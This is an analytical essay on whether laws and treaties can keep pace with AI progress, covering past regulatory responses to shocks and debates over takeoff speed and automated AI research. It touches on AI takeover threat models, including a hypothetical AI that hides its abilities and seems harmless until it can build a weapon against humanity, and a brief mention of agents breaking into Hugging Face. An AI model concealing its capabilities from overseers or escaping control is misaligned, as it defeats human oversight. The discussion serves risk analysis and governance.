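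Recognising a problem can take longer than all the later steps towards a treaty. The Global Health Centre (2021) contrasts pandemics, which arrive suddenly, with environmental threats that built up for decades before they were widely recognised. Visible harm to people or animals often prompted treaty talks, but with mercury the talks came decades after the harm was visible. In 1956, doctors in the Japanese town of Minamata reported an unexplained nervous-system illness, which was later traced to fish poisoned by a chemical factory. Japan and other countries passed their own rules on mercury long before governments agreed in 2009 to negotiate a treaty, so most of the 633 months in the table went into recognising mercury as an international problem. The treaty then took another eight and a half years.

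### After a shock

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had a draft ready eight days after the attacks because it had asked for several of the powers in earlier years and Congress had refused them. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, and most of it took effect immediately.

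The fastest treaty in the table followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn others of radioactive releases that could cross their borders. It entered into force a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Only three states had to ratify it first. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, so its experts could draft the convention in four weeks that summer.

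The convention covers what a government must tell its neighbours after an accident. Governments took until September 1994 to sign a Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with the design, siting and operation of power plants. It entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident, whereas the first convention, produced by the same agency after the same disaster, took six months. Notifying neighbours requires very little of a government, but meeting safety standards can mean rebuilding or closing power stations. Even the slower convention has no penalties and relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

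The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, but many of its rules took years longer. The Treasury published its plan for reform nine months after the failure, and President Obama signed the Act in July 2010. Congress had left many of the hardest questions to regulators, who had to write nearly 400 rules. By the law firm Davis Polk's count, they had finished about 70 percent of them after six years. Most banks did not have to comply with the Volcker Rule, which bars them from certain speculative trades with their own money, until July 2015. The securities regulator adopted a rule on recovering executives' bonuses in October 2022, more than twelve years after the signing.

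Shocks speed up European laws too. Parliament used its urgent procedure 61 times between 2019 and 2024, mostly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and these laws took an average of 1.7 months. They were narrow and often temporary. Many released money or relaxed an existing rule, and there was little opposition. A law to increase ammunition production took less than three months from proposal to signature.

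The migration crisis of 2015 was as large a shock, but the member governments disagreed about who should be responsible for the people arriving. The Commission proposed new asylum rules in 2016, the Council blocked the main ones, and the Commission tried again in 2020 with a package that passed in May 2024. Everyone had recognised the problem within months, so nearly all of the delay was in L.

In the fast cases, somebody had a draft or at least a worked-out idea beforehand, the rule was narrow, and few parties could block it. Many of these rules probably also moved quickly because they gave governments powers or money they wanted, or asked little of them. The slow cases required banks, reactor operators or governments to give up something valuable, so those parties had strong reasons to contest the details. Strict rules for AI developers would belong with the slow cases, because the companies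 are rich, they know more about the technology than regulators do, and a delay of a few months can be worth a great deal to them.

Judging the effect of shocks only from the laws that followed them would also be a mistake, because it leaves out the shocks after which nothing passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, after another school massacre.

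### When do disasters change policy?

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to explain why some disasters change policy and others do not. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, mainly affects one place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because it keeps officials and companies from deciding how the event is described before anyone else hears of it. An accident inside an AI laboratory that the company kept secret, or disclosed only months later, would not meet this condition.

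A focusing event attracts attention but does not change policy by itself. Groups that have long wanted a change can use the attention to argue that the current policy has failed, while those who benefit from the policy try to present the event as a freak accident or as something existing rules can handle. Birkland studied this contest in congressional hearings and news coverage on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

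Oil spills were his clearest case of change. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for spills and whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Eight days earlier, a congressman had introduced the House bill that became the Oil Pollution Act. The spill broke the deadlock because it was so bad that the oil industry's allies could no longer defend doing nothing, and President Bush signed the Act in August 1990. The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, but owners could keep some older ships in service until 2015.

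Earthquakes and hurricanes do similar kinds of damage, but Birkland found that Congress treated them differently. Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised community with proposals for safer buildings and better research, and Congress listened to them after an earthquake. No comparable group existed for hurricanes. After a hurricane, politicians talked mostly about relief money and much less about reducing future damage. The nuclear industry and its opponents were both well organised. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave them more to argue about, since opponents could point to the accident and the industry could point to how little radiation had escaped.

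These findings fit the faster cases above, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines and the Justice Department's old requests already existed when the shock came. They also suggest that an AI accident may not produce good rules, because it will help whichever group has a proposal ready, and that proposal may have little to do with the accident's cause.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments had learned from disasters or merely reacted to them. One of his examples was TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed new security measures within three months. Investigators later concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. Some of the measures may have been worth having, but the crash was not evidence for them. In later work, Birkland pointed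 out that officials often publish "lessons learned" reports too soon after a disaster for anyone to have learned much, mainly to show that they are doing something.

He also thought that one lesson could displace another. After 2001 the American government reorganised its emergency agencies around terrorism, and in his view this weakened their preparation for natural disasters in the years before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005.

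### The case for slow lawmaking

Legislatures are slow partly by design. Hearings, second readings and votes in two chambers give opponents time to find mistakes, and they make it harder for those in power to pass laws in their own interest. The European Parliament admits in its account of the crisis years that acting quickly sometimes meant less than full democratic scrutiny. Its members were more worried about an emergency clause in the EU treaties that lets the Council act without Parliament. The Commission used the clause for five proposals in the decade before the pandemic and for fourteen between 2020 and 2023.

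The PATRIOT Act is the standard example of the danger of legislating quickly after a shock. Congress passed it six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and few members had time to read the final text. One section allowed the government to demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the government secretly relied on it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public found out in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised such a programme, and Congress ended it that June, nearly fourteen years after passing the Act.

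Some legislators had foreseen the danger and insisted on expiry dates for sixteen of the surveillance powers. When those powers came up for renewal, Congress made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date has some value because it forces a vote, but by then the agencies have built their work around the powers and can argue that removing them would be dangerous.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects AI to reach this level within a year or two if current trends hold, and he thinks even the more active governments are at least a year behind.

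Yet he considers much of the slowness reasonable. Governments have grave powers and should usually not use them in a hurry. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. He adds that in 2023 and 2024, AI looked like the latest consumer app to people who considered only what it could already do. Even legislators who believed the warnings could not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them.

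Amodei supports this with Anthropic's experience writing its own rules. He found that when the company set a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it was very likely that minor items would take up 95 percent of the effort and that some of the biggest risks would be missing. A company can revise its own policy in weeks, but Amodei notes that legislation is much harder to revise. He cites this problem as a reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

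He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Hayek's argument implies that regulators who know too little should wait, but by the time they know enough, they may no longer be able to act. Amodei's answer was to start with transparency laws, such as SB 53, and use what they revealed to write stricter ones. In June 2026 he said the time for stricter laws had come. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government to be able to block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

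Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate, so he has an interest in rules that his company can easily meet. His timetable is a more serious problem. He waited for evidence before asking for binding rules, which was probably the best way to avoid bad ones. But if he is right that AI could reach his "country of geniuses" in a year or two, a federal law that took as long as SB 53 to get from the first bill to the first day of compliance would take effect at about the same time or later.

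## Why do some expect years of dangerous but survivable AI systems?

People who expect years of dangerous but survivable AI think there will be many systems strong enough to cause alarm but too weak to be catastrophic. Some also think that very capable AI would take a long time to change much outside a computer, because companies have to adopt it and experiments have to be run.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human preferences, gave the best-known argument for intermediate systems in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Without that ordering the prediction would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Christiano was predicting a middle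 stage in which growth is several times faster than today's but not yet explosive.

### A weaker version usually comes first

Christiano's premises were that a poor version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a poor version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact as a good version. If both are true, somebody will build the poor version first, and it will transform the world before the good version exists.

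Investors' incentives give the argument some support. Christiano thought that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile six months earlier for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and make enormous profits in the meantime. Competition would therefore keep producing systems close behind the best one. But it would not necessarily leave much time between an AI that could transform the world and one that could take it over. Six months is less time than the European Union needed to postpone part of its AI Act.

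He thought the argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The nuclear analogy is awkward for optimists because no weaker atomic bomb preceded the one the United States tested in July 1945, and only the arsenals grew gradually.

On Christiano's view, governments would face the most powerful AI in a world where "everything is already going crazy", rather than one much like 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. People who had watched weaker systems upend whole industries would need little persuading that stronger ones could be dangerous. They could also test how systems slightly below human level behave. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds the drawback that with so many companies and governments involved, there would be plenty of chances to influence the outcome but nobody would control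 it.

Even in 2018, Christiano expected the process to take only a few years, and he warned that people could easily "drop the ball" if they had not prepared.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but doubted that they have much effect. He pointed out that there was certainly an almost-working nuclear reactor about an hour before the first working one.

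Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably true but that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. The reactor example shows how such a stage could be short. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing until something stops it. These rates differ by 0.2 percent, and no pile of uranium between them stays in an intermediate state for very long.

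Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what chimpanzees show about AI progress. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and have roughly four times as many neurons, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have developed nothing close to the technology required. An earlier increase of about the same size, between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, had no such effect. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can produce the abilities that make up general intelligence all at once. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, so easy changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, want useful systems and would adopt such a change as soon as they found it.

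Alexander tried putting the comparison on a calendar. Some seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of about 500 million years since complex animals became widespread. If one stretches the history of AI since 1955 over the same span, seven million years corresponds to about one year. He called the comparison very forced, and Christiano persuaded him not to put much weight on the example. That seems right to me as well, if only because anyone can find an analogy for the speed they already expect. <br>

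Yudkowsky had two more practical objections, which matter more for institutions. Regulators may take years to allow imperfect technology onto the market, so AI could become catastrophic before its weaker versions had much effect on the economy. He once said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI could also hide what it can do. Alexander imagines a system with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon against humanity, so its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. During that year outsiders would see slower progress than they expected, and D, the time they need to recognise the danger, would grow by a year.

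Events since 2018 have partly supported each of them. Companies have sold a long series of AI models, most of them moderate improvements on the last, much as Christiano expected. But world output still grows at about 3 percent a year, with no sign of the economic upheaval he thought would come first. When Alexander wrote about the debate, Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

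### Davidson's estimate

In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long a continuous takeoff would last. He measured from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. He counted tasks AI could automate, whether or not any company was using it for them yet.

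His model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result counts as a doubling of the hardware. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all the tasks than to do a fifth of them, and then how fast developers would cross that gap. If the gap is a factor of G and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing it takes

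log G / log g years.

As an illustration, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross. If AI then begins to speed up research, so that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year from the halfway point, the second half takes one year instead of two. The whole crossing then takes three years, without a sudden jump at any stage.

Davidson's probabilities appear in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* and assume that AI able to do all these tasks arrives by 2100. He also gave a version that counts only AI research and development tasks.

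| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Whole economy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The median for the whole economy was thus about three years. The estimate for AI research was longer because it measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and progress would be speeding up.

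Neither measure of takeoff gives the time institutions would have to respond. An AI could become dangerous well before it can do 20 percent of cognitive work, or unstoppable before it can do all of it. Still, Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was three years, roughly what the AI Act took from proposal to signature. He also gave a one-in-five chance that takeoff would last at least ten years, long enough for institutions to get a rule wrong and fix it.

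In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerously steep. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI being able to do all cognitive tasks.

His later work leaned further towards a fast takeoff. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that AI might improve its own software fast enough to produce an intelligence explosion even if the supply of chips did not grow. His 2023 median is best read as one researcher's estimate, made before companies used AI agents for much of their programming.

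### AI as a normal technology

Others accept that AI will be powerful but expect its effects to take decades. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs, and that past technologies are a good guide to how it will spread. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

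Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish between developing a capability, using it in products and spreading it through the economy, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. After a better model is released, a hospital still has to find out whether it works on its patients, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the riskiest uses of AI to spread most slowly, because they think people learn to be most cautious where mistakes do the most harm. For example, Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a hospital in Michigan, it missed two thirds of the cases. Nobody could have learned that without using it on real patients, and the discovery made other hospitals more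 careful.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have many chances to learn from small failures. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, along with better evidence about what AI is doing. They oppose drastic measures to restrict the technology in advance. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, such measures would make its actual problems worse. For example, control of powerful AI could become more concentrated, and fewer people would be working on defences.

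Slow adoption gives much less protection against an AI that becomes dangerous inside the company developing it, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can limit what an AI is able to do as well as how clever it is, and they expect controlling AI systems to become a growing share of human work. Inside the company, such control depends on how well it supervises its own experiments.

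Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also excludes fast takeoff by assumption. They call the forecast their median expectation, put no probabilities on it, and say they see no need to look beyond the world they describe because they reject fast takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a few years. They found it hard to identify any middle ground. The difficulty is that they expect institutions to learn mainly from experience, and in *AI 2027* the crucial experience comes too late.

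In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan stated the condition openly. He called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, makes future effects very different from past ones. He said that people should take this possibility seriously but that he was not losing sleep over it. He also acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, the two fields most likely to produce such a change. On The Ezra Klein Show in October, he was still defending the comparison with earlier technologies (*Intelligence Isn’t Power*, 2026).

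Most of the disagreement is about that condition. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and still expect institutions to have only six months to respond.

### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Some also expect delay because even a superintelligent system would need time to acquire new knowledge. Archimedes was as gifted as almost any later scientist, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebra, calculus and two thousand years of measurements. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this example to argue that intelligence speeds up the choice of what to test but not the test itself. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

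Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, turned the argument into a simple model. A researcher, human or artificial, faces a pile of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would be productive to test. (This r has nothing to do with the returns to research effort that the next section discusses.) With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. The chance that a given test is productive is therefore

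β + (1 − β)r.

If 10 percent of hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent researcher with an intelligence of β = 0.9 has a 91 percent chance of success on each test, while an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a 19 percent chance. The superintelligent researcher therefore advances about 4.8 times as fast. If only 1 percent are productive, it advances 8.3 times as fast. The advantage disappears if every hypothesis is productive, and it can never exceed the ratio of the two intelligences, here nine to one, however hard the problem gets.

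Luuk then simulated searches in which each test took either one unit of time, as in software, or a hundred units, as in a laboratory. Even a perfect researcher with β = 1 needed about 902 units to finish in the laboratory, compared with 9.4 in software. He also added approval gates, where the researcher had to wait for permission. In software, these cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. A researcher that wastes no time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting, so approval gates slow it down proportionately more.

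If a laboratory test takes a month, the perfect researcher finishes in about nine months and the ordinary researcher, going by the simulated ratios, in about seven years. If tests are a hundred times faster, as in software, the perfect researcher needs less than three days. Even where the physical world sets a minimum time, a superintelligence could do in under a year what would otherwise take most of a decade. Nine months is much better than three days, but few legislatures could do much in that time.

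Part of the model's conclusion also follows from its assumptions. Luuk fixes the length of a test regardless of intelligence, but a clever scientist might design one experiment to settle several questions or find the answer in existing data. His limit on the advantage follows from treating intelligence as a probability between zero and one. He describes the simulation as an illustration, not a model of actual AI systems.

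Despite these objections, the underlying point still holds for many technologies. Researchers running a clinical trial have to wait for patients to recover or die, and a factory takes time to build however good the plans are.

Luuk concedes that purely digital fields are an exception, because trial and error there can run at computer speed. AI research is largely such a field, since its experiments consist of training and testing models, which takes time on expensive chips but no clinical trials. He also considers what he calls a "disaster waiting to happen", in which dangerous equipment already exists and only a password or an approval procedure protects it. The AI would then not need to discover anything about physics. Luuk proposes putting physical steps back into the process, such as keys and approvals from several people, so that a digital system cannot complete a dangerous action by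 itself.

### Does continuous progress leave enough time?

AI capability can grow smoothly and still grow very fast. Suppose some measure of it doubles every two months. Each day's system is only about 1.1 percent better than the previous day's, and engineers could stop and study any version. But after a year capability has doubled six times, so the latest system is 64 times as capable as the first by that measure.

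Let C₁ be the level of first dangerous capability, C₂ the level of decisive capability and T the doubling time. The response window is then

W = T × log₂(C₂ / C₁).

If decisive capability lies six doublings above the first dangerous capability, a two-month doubling time gives a window of one year and a twelve-month doubling time gives six years, though growth is equally smooth in both cases. Suppose institutions need six months to recognise a danger and three years to get a rule in force, as in the opening example. The doubling time would have to be more than seven months for their rule to apply before decisive capability arrived. At the two-month pace, capability would double 21 times before the rule applied, increasing about two-million-fold.

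The Soviet nuclear stockpile took more than eleven years to double nine times. At one doubling every two months, nine doublings would take a year and a half.

Continuous progress still gives people weaker systems to learn from, but they need time to investigate what went wrong. By the end of a four-month investigation, the newest system would be four times as capable as the one investigated, and the recommendations might already be out of date.

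Six doublings is only an assumption, and the gap between the first dangerous system and a decisive one could be much larger. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is between six and seven doublings, and neither could have overthrown a government. If decisive capability required a millionfold increase over the first dangerous system, a two-month doubling time would leave more than three years. Nobody knows how large the gap is or has a measure of capability on which equal steps reliably bring equal increases in danger. The doubling time could also change, especially if AI takes over AI research.

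### What Christiano thinks now

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was very uncertain, ranging from several months to several years.

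Christiano was more worried about what would happen once AI did all AI research, because better AI researchers could then produce still better ones. He thought the existing evidence was very uncertain but suggested that this loop might overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

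If nine years of progress happened in six months, progress would be 18 times faster. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. At the faster rate, the progress that used to happen in that time would take about ten days.

Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He gave these numbers to convey his beliefs, not as the output of a model. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems powerful enough to overthrow a government, within a year if developers did not slow down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

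Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports some of Paul Christiano's reasons for this estimate. Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by the evaluator METR that AI progress had sped up. He also called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months, possibly a year. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety reasons, a thief could carry on with its methods. He admitted that few people shared this view. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

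Christiano still seems to expect continuous progress, so this is probably not a surrender to Yudkowsky. In September, he described a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next. He told Patel that people would probably lose control "at some point during that process", and he expected better training methods to help for the next few generations of models. In principle, a weaker system could precede every stronger one, but he now thinks people may have only a few months to use all these weaker systems.

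Christiano no longer counts on a slow takeoff. Under his 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Output has not yet doubled that quickly, so his November scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in late 2027, would be a fast takeoff unless superintelligence took years to have much effect on the economy. The scenario would also contradict his expectation that weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived.

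His view has changed less than it seems to have. In 2018 he already thought the transition might take only a few years, and he later put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He isn't certain of a short takeoff now either, and still sees a two-thirds chance that superintelligence won't arrive within the year, even if nobody slows down.

Some well-informed people are much less alarmed about the next few years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while Erdil put it at about 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Full automation in 2040 would probably leave enough time to pass several laws and agree on one or two treaties. Even so, Erdil agreed with Kokotajlo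 that society needs a plan for the faster case, since a one-in-five chance of running out of time within about two years is too large to ignore.

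## How could software improvements alone compress years of AI progress into months?

Forecasts that institutions will have very little time to respond depend mostly on automated AI research, in which each improvement can speed up the search for the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since modelled the process consider this an open question, because improvements also get harder to find.

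A software-only intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration driven by better algorithms, data and training methods, with no need for more or better chips. The loop has three steps:

1. AI systems do research: they propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. The research produces AI systems that are more capable, or that need less computing power for the same work.
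3. The company sets the new systems to work on research. The same chips can now run more of them, and each may also be a better researcher than its predecessor.

The workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used around 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, which may be wrong at first. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand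 people.

Better chips help engineers design better chips, but each round of this feedback loop takes years because someone has to manufacture the new chips and often build a factory first. By contrast, a company can use a better training method in its next experiment. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares the speeds of several such loops: replacing the machines that print circuits onto chips takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and an AI can improve its own scaffolding, the ordinary software that lets a model use tools, in seconds.

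### When does the loop speed up?

Adding AI researchers speeds up progress only if their number grows faster than the problems get harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The one after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. If this pattern continued, the doublings would keep getting shorter, and their number would grow without limit as the eight-month mark approached.

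Now suppose each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, so the first requires two, the second six and the third eighteen. The doublings then take two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

The returns to research effort, r, put this in a single number. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is the level of software and R is all the research effort so far, then A grows in proportion to

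Rʳ.

Once AI does all the research, the effort per month is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but twice as large a workforce supplies it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

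2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 2.8. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient and is improving at ten times the original rate. The ten doublings together take about 20 months, or 4.4 times as long as the first.

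| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace, in first doublings | In months, if the first takes 4.5 | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | never | never | – |
| 1 | 100% | never | never | – |
| 1.2 | 89% | 8.2 | 37 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 79% | 4.4 | 20 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 72% | 3.2 | 14 | 130-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever. With r = 1.9, a company needs only a 130-fold improvement to reach a tenfold pace. With r = 1.2, it needs a millionfold improvement and may run out of possible improvements first. r would also fall as software approached its limits. If r stayed above 1, the equations would give infinite progress on a definite date, which Chan and colleagues treat as the point where the model stops working.

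Software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation cuts the first doubling to one month. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year, starting from AI that is already as good as human experts at AI research.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast human research effort has grown with how fast software has improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, Epoch AI) makes this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

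All three estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.7 and 0.4, so the data are also consistent with a loop that fades.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledged weaknesses in their data. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision technique used in the Transformer. They also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger computers, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

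Other omissions tend to make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they mostly treat a smarter model as equivalent to more copies of an existing one. Even a vast number of copies of GPT-2 would do no useful research, so an estimate that ignores quality may greatly understate the value of a smarter model.

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to correct for such problems in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

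- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable;
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training;
- down to 3, because the computing power for experiments would stop growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger computers;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all the research.

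They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around that last number. Such a wide range seems reasonable, since some of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, and the first adjustment relies on toy experiments and studies of human productivity.

### How much faster, and how soon?

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how long the pace of progress would take to increase tenfold after full automation. They averaged the estimates for the three fields and used 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling. The increase would take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. They ignored limits on computing power and data, so this is how fast the loop could go without such constraints.

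Davidson and Houlden took more into account. They imagined a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stayed the same. They then ran a large number of simulations, drawing four numbers at random each time:

- the immediate speed-up in software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8;
- r;
- how much is lost when many researchers work at the same time;
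- how far software could still improve, from 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

AI went from GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, to the model behind the first ChatGPT in three years. Davidson and Houlden thought about half of such progress comes from software and half from more computing power. To match three ordinary years with software alone, a company would therefore need six years' worth of software progress.

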